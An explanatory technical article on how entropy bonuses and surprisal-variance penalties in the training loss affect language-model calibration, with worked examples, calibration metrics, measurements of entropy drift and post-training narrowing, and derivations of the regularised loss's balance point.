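# Entropy and variance regularisation of language-model outputs and its effect on calibration

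## How language models express confidence, and what the added loss terms are

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called its parameters, to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. The resulting model can be overconfident, for example by assigning 95% probability to answers of which only 70% are right. Entropy and variance regularisation are meant to prevent this during training by adding a term to the *loss*, the number that training minimises. The term depends on how spread out or how uneven the model's probabilities are.

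### From logits to a loss

For each token in the vocabulary, the model computes a *logit*, a number that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The probabilities for all tokens at one position form the *output distribution*. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

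Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Surprisal | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.386 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Sydney | 0.693 | 2 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 0.347 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.260 |
| Perth | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 2.079 | 0.260 |
| Total | | 8 | 1 | | 1.213 |

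The *surprisal* of a token with probability p is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −log p. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and less probable tokens have higher surprisal. *Entropy* is the average surprisal under the model's own distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 1.213 in the example (the column entries are rounded). With four tokens, entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to log 4 = 1.386, when all four are equally likely.

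The *likelihood loss*, which many papers call cross-entropy or log loss, is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually occur in the training text. If the next word is "Canberra", this position contributes 0.693; if it is "Perth", it contributes 2.079. Researchers often quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to this average. Unlike the likelihood loss, entropy depends only on the output distribution, so it is the same whichever token comes next.

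In principle, the likelihood loss already favours accurate probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes the relevant idea from statistics. A *proper scoring rule* is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, and it is strictly proper if no other probabilities reach that minimum. The likelihood loss is strictly proper. Suppose one word follows a context 70% of the time and a second word follows it otherwise. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99.

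That guarantee concerns the average over the true distribution, but training uses a finite sample. Most long contexts occur only once in the training text, so the loss on each keeps falling as the model's probability for its single continuation approaches 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect in classifiers, where a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. During part of one training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the likelihood loss on those images got worse, which means the network's labels improved but the probabilities it gave them became less accurate.

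### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" refers to at least three quantities in this literature. One is *token probability*, the probability a model assigns to a token at one position, such as the 0.5 on "Canberra" in the table above.

*Answer confidence* is the probability that a complete answer is right. A common estimate is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, this gives 0.648. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.865 in this example. The product is the probability of one exact wording, which can differ from answer confidence because a correct answer may have dozens of wordings and a likely wording may be false. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, address this problem in two ways. For tasks with a fixed set of labels,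 they divide the probability of the chosen label by the total probability of all permitted labels. For open-ended answers, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase in the model's text, such as "I am 80% sure". *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, notes that ordinary training does not explicitly aim at this skill. The model generates a confidence number as tokens, like any other text, so the number can be expected to be meaningful only if a loss rewards the right one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds hedging and refusal as signals that users interpret, and warns that a model can do well on one kind of confidence and badly on another.

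*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the probability of an answer's tokens can change greatly while the model's stated confidence stays fixed. The experiment used five open models and four question-answering datasets, fixed each model's answer and stated confidence, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. Scores were below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The same model can therefore look underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on which prompt precedes them.

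These entropy and variance terms act directly only on token probabilities. They affect answer confidence and stated confidence only indirectly, by changing the model's parameters. For example, when a model is completing the phrase "I am … % sure", an entropy bonus at that position rewards spreading probability over "60", "80" and "95". This makes the stated number less predictable, but does not push it towards how often the model is right. Indirect effects can still be real. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only the initial stage of training, are remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their whole answers, although their training objective concerns single tokens. Whether a given regulariser's effect carries over in this way has to be tested by experiment.

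### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 0.6.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers. With ten answers in two groups:

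| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 5 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lower confidence | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both groups, so this model is overconfident.

ECE does not measure *discrimination*, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The six right and four wrong answers above make 24 pairs. If every answer has its group's average confidence, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and equal confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 0.71.

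The *Brier score* is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and like the likelihood loss it is a proper scoring rule. Lower is better. Suppose someone now replaces the confidences of these ten answers without changing the answers themselves:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
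|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Assigning every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy brings ECE to zero but removes all information about which answers to trust. The Brier score gets worse because it penalises this loss of information. A regulariser that pushes all confidences towards the average could achieve a low ECE this way, so ECE alone is weak evidence that training has improved a model's confidence.

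ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Guo and colleagues use 15 groups of equal width in confidence, while Xie and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. In Kim and Kang's study, the choice of estimator moved the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the prompt moved it by 0.287. Changing the prompt also raised the AUROC of the token scores from 0.568 to 0.757, even though the answers were identical.

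Whether calibration or AUROC is more useful depends on how a system is used, though Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployed systems. Calibration matters when a person needs to know whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a system only sends its least certain tenth of answers to a human checker, its confidence scores just need to rank the answers correctly, which is what AUROC measures.

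### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and temperature

A regulariser can be added at several stages of training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on example prompts and responses, usually with the likelihood loss. Xie and colleagues argue that this favours calibration, because minimising the loss moves the model's distribution towards that of the data. Their argument assumes that the examples represent the task, and the finite-sample problem above still applies.

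*Reinforcement learning* scores responses that the model has generated, for instance 1 for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses. The objective is to maximise reward, and nothing in it ties the model's probabilities to frequencies in data. According to Xie and colleagues' analysis, repeated updates concentrate probability on responses with even a slight advantage, which sharpens the distribution and produces overconfidence.

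*Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one number T before the softmax, without changing the trained parameters. T is fitted on examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the four probabilities in the example about Australia flatten to 0.369, 0.261, 0.185 and 0.185, and "Canberra" is still on top. Since the highest-ranked choice never changes, the method corrects a classifier's confidence without reducing its accuracy, which makes it a baseline for any training-time regulariser.

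### The combined loss and its signs

The general form of the regularised objective is:

loss = likelihood loss − β × entropy + γ × variance

The entropy of the output distribution is averaged over positions in the text, and β and γ set the strength of each added term. When both are zero, only the likelihood loss remains.

The entropy term comes from *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), which describes putting all the probability on one class as a symptom of overfitting. The term's effect depends heavily on its weight, β. Suppose a sharper distribution than the example gives "Canberra" 0.97 and each other city 0.01, and the next token is "Canberra". At β = 0.1, the sharper distribution has the lower total loss, 0.014 against 0.572. At β = 1, the example distribution has the lower loss, −0.520 against −0.137, even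 though it gives the right token only half the probability. Both cases can occur in practice, since the best weights that Pereyra and colleagues found ranged from 0.1 for one image task to 2.5 for translation.

Wei, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *A Cognitive Regularizer for Language Modeling*, added a loss term that penalises the variance of the surprisals of the observed tokens within one text. Three tokens with surprisals 1, 1 and 4 have the same average as three tokens with surprisal 2 each, so the likelihood loss is the same for both sequences. Their variances are 2 and 0, so the penalty is lower for the even sequence. They based the term on the psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers spread information evenly over an utterance, and gave it small weights, from 0.006 to 0.05. Penalising a different variance, such as that of surprisal across the vocabulary at a single position, would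 have different effects.

People who propose such terms for calibration hope that the entropy term will reduce overconfidence, the variance term will make confidence steadier, and the two together will reduce confident errors. The last hope is the most indirect because neither term contains any information about whether an answer is true, so an entropy bonus discourages justified confidence as well as unjustified confidence. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) addresses a related problem by applying its extra term only to examples whose content the model already knows, where confidence rises fastest during fine-tuning. That term can be the one from Pereyra and colleagues or *label smoothing*, which takes a small share of the target probability from the observed token and spreads it evenly over all tokens. With a share of 0.1 and four tokens, the target is 0.925 for the observed token and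 0.025 for each of the others. The entropy and variance terms come from separate lines of work, and there appears to be no controlled study of both in one loss for text generation.

Authors use the phrase "entropy penalty" for terms with opposite effects. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) adds λ times entropy to the loss, which makes distributions sharper, and notes that earlier entropy penalties almost always had the other sign. *PAEC* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, pushes entropy up with a "lower-bound entropy penalty" that is zero while average entropy stays above a floor and grows as entropy drops below it. Pereyra and colleagues call their term a confidence penalty but also write of "penalizing the entropy", although their loss rewards it. Here, an *entropy bonus* is any term that rewards high entropy (loss minus β times entropy), including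 the confidence penalty. An *entropy penalty* is any term that rewards low entropy (loss plus λ times entropy).

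## Measurements of existing models: whether their entropy is too low or too high

An entropy bonus flattens output distributions, so it can help only where they are too sharp, and it makes the error worse where they are already too flat. Base models drift towards too much entropy when they generate long passages. *Post-training*, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, lowers entropy, in some models too far.

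### A standard for the right amount of entropy

No single value of entropy is correct, since some texts are harder to predict than others. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, therefore compared a model's entropy with its likelihood loss on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal:

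E[−log p(Ŷ | X)] = E[−log p(Y | X)]

Here X is a prompt, Ŷ is a continuation the model generates, Y is a human continuation of the same prompt, and p is the probability the model gives to a whole continuation. The left side is the model's entropy over its own generations, and the right side is its likelihood loss. Dividing both by the number of tokens gives figures per step. Entropy above the likelihood loss is a sign of underconfidence, and entropy below it of overconfidence.

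In the earlier example of a context that one word follows 70% of the time and a second word otherwise, four models that differ in the probability they give the first word would compare as follows:

| Probability of the first word | Entropy | Likelihood loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.765 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.632 | +0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

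The model in the last row passes the test even though its probabilities are wrong, because a model that gives every word the same probability has the same surprisal whatever comes next. The test also averages over prompts, so a model that is too sharp on half of them and too flat on the rest can pass. Cao and colleagues derive the condition from ordinary calibration by replacing the right-or-wrong outcome with the likelihood loss and dropping the requirement that the match hold separately at each level of entropy. The resulting test checks average sharpness and gives little evidence about whether a particular answer is trustworthy.

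### The upward drift in generated text

Braverman and colleagues tested four language models, including two Transformers. In all four, the entropy of generated text was higher than the likelihood loss on human text. Expressed as perplexity, the smallest increase was from 28.1 to 34.7, and the largest, in OpenAI's GPT-2, was from 23.7 to 61.2. GPT-2's increase equals about 0.95 nats (natural-log units) per word. Roughly, GPT-2 had 24 plausible next words to choose from when reading human text and 61 when continuing its own. Entropy started close to the likelihood loss and rose as the passage grew longer.

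The usual explanation is accumulated error. The model learns to predict the next token of human text, but during generation it has to continue its own text, including any odd tokens it has picked. An odd token makes the context less like the training data, which makes the next prediction less certain and another odd token more likely.

Accuracy at single steps gives little protection. Let ε be the average amount per token by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. Braverman and colleagues prove that, after a slight smoothing of the model to rule out extremely small probabilities, its entropy per token differs from its likelihood loss by at most

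√(2ε(T + 1)) × (log M + log(1/ε)/T).

For an excellent model with ε = 0.001, a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this limit is 15.3 nats. Entropy per token cannot exceed log M, which is 10.8 nats, so the limit excludes no possible value. The limit also applies equally to errors in either direction, so the theorem alone would allow entropy to fall. The rise in entropy is therefore an observation about the models tested.

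### Whether larger models drift less

GPT-2 is old and small, so the problem may be smaller in better models. Cao and colleagues measured it in 19 base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). The models continued Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from WritingPrompts and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. For each example, the model received 128 tokens of human text, preceded by the writing prompt or programming problem if there was one, and generated up to 1,024 more tokens. Each setting had 5,000 examples.

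The likelihood loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly from the first token to the last, while the entropy of the generated text rose. On the two prose datasets, entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models, but on code it rose less in the larger models.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of generation. A program learns by counting m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. If it later generates a token it saw only once in training, it "derails" and draws from a higher-entropy distribution from then on. The excess entropy at step t is roughly t × q × C, where q is the chance of derailing at each step and C is the extra entropy after derailing. With more training data, q shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). A thousand times more data makes derailing ten times rarer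 when α = 1.5, but hardly helps when α is close to 1, because the added data keeps introducing new rare tokens.

Word frequencies in the three datasets give values of α, and these predict how fast calibration error should fall with scale. The exponents fitted to the actual models are close to the predictions:

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
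| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

An exponent of −0.13 means that cutting the error tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger. The link to word frequencies is less secure than the measurements because it rests on three datasets. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, over which a power law with α below 1 cannot sum to 1, so the WikiText prediction uses the formula outside its valid range. The newer families improve faster than the older ones, and Cao and colleagues suspect the cause is a late phase of pretraining on cleaner, less varied data. They could not check this because the developers of three of the four families have not published their training details.

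Passages scored worst on MAUVE, which measures how closely machine text resembles human text, when their entropy was very high or very low. Low-entropy passages from Qwen2.5-14B were repetitive or copied training text word for word, and high-entropy ones were incoherent. A base model that generates long texts therefore seems a poor candidate for an entropy bonus, which would raise entropy that is already too high.

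### Why lowering entropy has a cost

Sharpening the distribution can reduce excess entropy. Text-generation programs commonly do this by *truncation*, which means discarding or shrinking the probabilities of unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the k most likely or using a temperature below 1. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Each reduction in temperature lowered entropy but raised the likelihood loss on human text. About the same temperature removed the calibration error at every model size.

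In the two-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the first word from the correct 0.7 to 0.845. Entropy falls to 0.432, but the likelihood loss rises to 0.677 because people still use the second word 30% of the time and the model now gives it too little probability. Discarding that word altogether would make the loss infinite. Cao and colleagues use the likelihood loss to measure diversity because a model can keep it low only by covering the full range of what people write.

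For the same reason, an *entropy penalty* could be of only limited help against the drift. The penalty ordinarily acts on the model's predictions for human-written training text. If a base model's entropy is about right on that text and becomes too high only when the model continues its own output, the penalty sharpens distributions that did not need sharpening. It might still reduce the number of odd tokens that start the drift, but with drawbacks similar to those of lowering the temperature.

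In theory, a model's entropy can be corrected without raising its likelihood loss. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of each whole text to the power 1 + α, where α is now an adjustable number unrelated to word frequencies, and rescale the results to sum to 1. They then choose the α that gives the lowest likelihood loss. At that minimum the slope of the loss is zero, which means that the adjusted model's entropy equals its likelihood loss. The loss cannot be higher than the original model's, because α = 0 gives back that model. However, rescaling whole texts requires summing over every possible text of a given length, which no computer can do. Ordinary temperature scaling avoids this sum by rescaling one token at a time.

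Cao and colleagues prove that a faster procedure exists. It changes the score of each candidate token to

(1 + αₜ) × log p(token) − αₜ × (entropy of everything that would follow the token).

Suppose two tokens are equally likely, but the text after the first has an expected total entropy of 50 nats and the text after the second has 60. With αₜ = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. The procedure thus lowers the probability of tokens that lead to higher-entropy text, but can leave an uncertain choice unchanged if both options lead to text with similarly low entropy. An entropy penalty at a single position cannot distinguish these cases.

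The proof assumes that some efficient method can learn to predict future entropy with a small average error δ on new examples. The guarantee weakens in proportion to δ, and nobody has established how accurately a large network can make this prediction. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token, or 50 million predictors for 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical and present it as evidence that the trade-off is not inevitable.

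### How post-training changes the picture

Most people use post-trained models, which produce long, coherent answers. Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning, then training on human or automated preferences, then reinforcement learning. The parts that teach a model to follow requests are often called *instruction tuning*. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning acts like a lower temperature, reducing entropy and raising the likelihood loss, and that the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception, as its calibration error seemed to grow after instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how their software split text into tokens for those models.

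A higher likelihood loss on Wikipedia articles and stories is not necessarily a defect in an assistant, because a model that has learned to answer in one consistent style will predict other people's prose less well even if its answers are right. Entropy calibration therefore suits base models better than assistants.

The *branching factor* measures the same concentration without reference to human text. It is e raised to the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Post-training lowers it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a response it can fall from about 12 plausible next tokens to 1.2.

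Branching factors usually fall as a response gets longer, in both base models and assistants, which appears to contradict the upward drift. The sampling method probably explains this, because the branching-factor measurements keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which removes most of the rare tokens that start the drift. Replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens makes the branching factor jump and then fall again. So unfamiliar context does raise entropy, but entropy can fall again if no more odd tokens follow.

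Concentrating probability on fewer outputs has practical benefits. On science and mathematics questions, the base model Llama-3-70B got 78.0% right with cautious sampling but 63.5% when sampling from its full distribution. The post-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Post-training evidently removed some probability from mistakes, and an entropy bonus could restore it.

Low entropy becomes a calibration problem when confidence rises more than accuracy. The best-known evidence is the calibration plots from before and after post-training in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite that report for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports higher calibration error after instruction tuning across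 six open models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but systematically underconfident when they reasoned step by step first.

### Which stage is responsible

Developers of a few open models have released versions from intermediate stages of training, which helps show which stage concentrated the probability, as comparing only the base model with the finished assistant cannot. For story writing with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

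Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the newer Olmo 3 through three lines of post-training. Think is trained on long reasoning traces from two other models, Instruct is trained on a broader mix of sources, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This diversity is related to entropy but distinct from it. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

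| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity here on average, although it is often blamed for narrow outputs. Data seem to matter at least as much as method, since Think and Instruct went through the same three stages but lost diversity at different points. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of data, because Instruct's fine-tuning also had a different starting point. It began from the already narrowed Think model and recovered some of the diversity that model had lost.

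Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained. Measuring overall entropy would not distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests this more directly, because the right distribution is known. The experiment asked models to produce outcomes with stated probabilities and compared the frequencies over 200 attempts with the target, using total variation distance. This is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for a model that always gives the first of two outcomes when it should do so 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target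 than their base models by 0.15 for Llama 3.1, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the effect does not require reinforcement learning from human feedback. Further training in general does not explain the effect either, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions of additional tokens of ordinary pretraining, scored 0.168 against 0.203 for its base model. The distance does not distinguish distributions that are too sharp from those that are wrong in some other way, and the base models also missed some targets.

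The evidence from 2026 on entropy itself is thinner. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that text from Mistral's and other models has less entropy per word than a corpus of American English. But the estimates hardly changed with temperature, which should affect entropy directly, so they may be too coarse to be strong evidence. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length, it began reinforcement learning on mathematics with much lower entropy than its base model, and that its entropy was higher when the prompt format cut the reasoning short. In Olmo 3, by contrast, suppressing the reasoning did not make the final answers more varied. More uncertainty about individual tokens evidently need not produce more varied answers, which is a problem for any loss term that acts on tokens.

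None of these comparisons varied an entropy term while keeping the model and the data fixed. They can show which stage of training reduces diversity, but not whether an entropy bonus at that stage would restore correct alternatives or mostly add errors. That depends on how the bonus interacts with the likelihood loss during training.

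## What an entropy term does to the likelihood objective

An entropy bonus and the likelihood loss act on the same logits, and the balance between them sets the probabilities that training aims for. In almost every context, these differ from the true probabilities by an amount that depends on the entropy weight β and the vocabulary size. Pereyra and colleagues published the gradient of the entropy term. The formulas below for the balance point, the worked numbers, and the results on vocabulary size and thresholds are derived here from that gradient, and they have no experimental support unless the text names an experiment.

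### The push on each logit

The *gradient* of a loss on a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as the logit rises. Training moves in the direction that lowers the loss, so a positive gradient pushes a logit down and a negative one pushes it up. For the loss −log p(observed token) − βH at one position, the gradient on logit i is

pᵢ − yᵢ + βpᵢ(log pᵢ + H),

where yᵢ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for all others.

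The likelihood loss contributes pᵢ − yᵢ to the gradient for logit i. Gradient descent on this term raises the observed token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its token's probability. The term reaches zero only when the observed token has probability 1. Whichever token the text contains, the entropy bonus lowers the logits of tokens with probability above exp(−H), where H is the average surprisal, and raises the logits of less probable tokens.

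In the example about Australia, H is 1.213 and exp(−H) is 0.297, so only "Canberra" is above the threshold. If the next token is "Canberra" and β is 0.5, the gradients are:

| Token | Probability | Likelihood part | Entropy part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.500 | −0.500 | +0.130 | −0.370 |
| Sydney | 0.250 | +0.250 | −0.022 | +0.228 |
| Melbourne | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.054 | +0.071 |
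| Perth | 0.125 | +0.125 | −0.054 | +0.071 |

Here the entropy bonus cancels about a quarter of the likelihood gradient that raises the probability of "Canberra". As that probability approaches 1, the likelihood gradient shrinks faster than the entropy gradient, until the two cancel. An entropy penalty reverses the sign of the entropy gradient.

### Where the two parts balance

Suppose that token i follows some context with true probability qᵢ. Averaged over everything that can follow, yᵢ becomes qᵢ, and the gradient is zero when

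qᵢ = pᵢ[1 + β(log pᵢ + H(p))].

The regularised loss is convex in the probabilities, so this balance point is its only minimum. The formula gives the true probabilities q that would lead a model to report p. Finding p from q requires a numerical search because, as *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, the problem has no closed-form solution.

With two possible outcomes, the formula reduces to

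q = p + βp(1 − p) logit(p),

where logit(p) is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). For β = 0.5 and p = 0.80, the log odds are 1.386 and q is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.91. A model at the minimum therefore reports 80% for something that happens 91% of the time. Other weights give these reported probabilities:

| True probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
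| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | above 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

For any number of tokens, the ranking stays correct and the model never overstates the probability of the top token. The ranking stays correct because, with H fixed, the right-hand side of the formula rises with pᵢ wherever it is not negative. The most likely token always has a probability of at least exp(−H), so the bracket is at least 1 and q is at least as large as p. The minimum matches the true distribution only when all tokens are equally likely.

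The regularised loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule. In the example with a true probability of 0.91, its expected value is 0.151 for a prediction of 0.91 and 0.098 for a prediction of 0.80. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, the likelihood loss alone would give perfect calibration, and the entropy bonus could only make it worse. The bonus can improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from other sources, such as finite data or overfitting.

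If a context occurs only once in the training text, the likelihood loss alone favours giving its single continuation a probability of 1. With two possible outcomes and β = 0.5, adding the entropy bonus lowers this optimum to 0.90. That is closer to the true probability if the true probability is 0.7, but further from it if it is 0.99. The optimum depends on β and the number of possible tokens, but not on how predictable the text is. A real network shares parameters between contexts, so it will not settle at exactly 0.90 in every such context.

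*Focal loss*, a better-studied relative of the entropy bonus, has the same property. It multiplies the surprisal of the observed token by (1 − p)^γ, which reduces the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) that the loss preserves the ranking of the options but is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. Its minimum is underconfident whenever the top reported probability is between 0.5 and 1, and can be overconfident when that probability is low. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found that focal loss gave networks reliable confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain this by noting that deep networks tend to be overconfident, which the loss's underconfidence counteracts.

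They also derive a transformation that recovers the true probabilities from the distorted ones. The balance formula does the same for the entropy bonus, since q can be calculated from the reported p. But this is useful only if the model has learned the true minimum. For the context that occurred once, the formula turns 0.90 back into 1 and restores the overconfidence that the bonus was meant to remove.

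### Why the size of the vocabulary matters

For a token that never occurs in a given context, q is zero, and the balance formula gives p = exp(−H − 1/β). That is a tiny probability, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens. If one token is always correct and the other V − 1 share the remaining probability equally, the balance condition becomes

1/(βp) = logit(p) + log(V − 1).

With β = 0.1, the correct token gets a probability of 0.99995 when there are two possible outcomes and about 0.81 when there are 50,001. Each of the 50,000 wrong tokens has a probability of less than 0.000004, but their total is 19%. Sampling from the full distribution would therefore pick a wrong token at nearly one in five positions where only one token can be correct.

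The entropy term's effect increases abruptly with its weight, β. While the wrong tokens' total probability is small, it is roughly (V − 1) × exp(−1/β), where V is the vocabulary size. With 50,001 tokens, that is only 0.01% at β = 0.05, but at β = 1 a token that is always correct gets a probability of just 0.11. A weight that is harmless in a ten-category classifier can therefore take most of the probability away from the correct token in a language model. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) nevertheless predicts that weights of 1 or more will make a language model's use of stylistic features more uniform and closer to human text.

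Training may not reach the minimum, but trained models show signs of the same effect. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, measured entropy at 81% of its maximum in translation models trained with β = 0.76. For an always-correct token and a vocabulary of 10,000 to 50,000, the formula gives 88 or 89%. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* used β = 0.1 to fine-tune Llama-3-8B. With that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the formula gives an always-correct token a probability of 0.77. One sampled answer, about Atlantis, was mostly fluent English but had stray foreign letters and a fragment of computer vocabulary stuck to its words. The formula predicts this kind of error, but a single example cannot show how often it happens.

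The same paper attributes these errors to the gradient on rare tokens. It takes the gradient with respect to probabilities, which makes the entropy term's gradient grow without limit as a probability approaches zero. With respect to the logits, the entropy and likelihood gradients for an unobserved token both shrink with its probability, so no single rare token gets a strong push. But the ratio between them grows. The upward push from the entropy bonus is β(−log pᵢ − H) times the downward push from the likelihood loss, and it becomes the larger of the two once pᵢ falls below exp(−H − 1/β).

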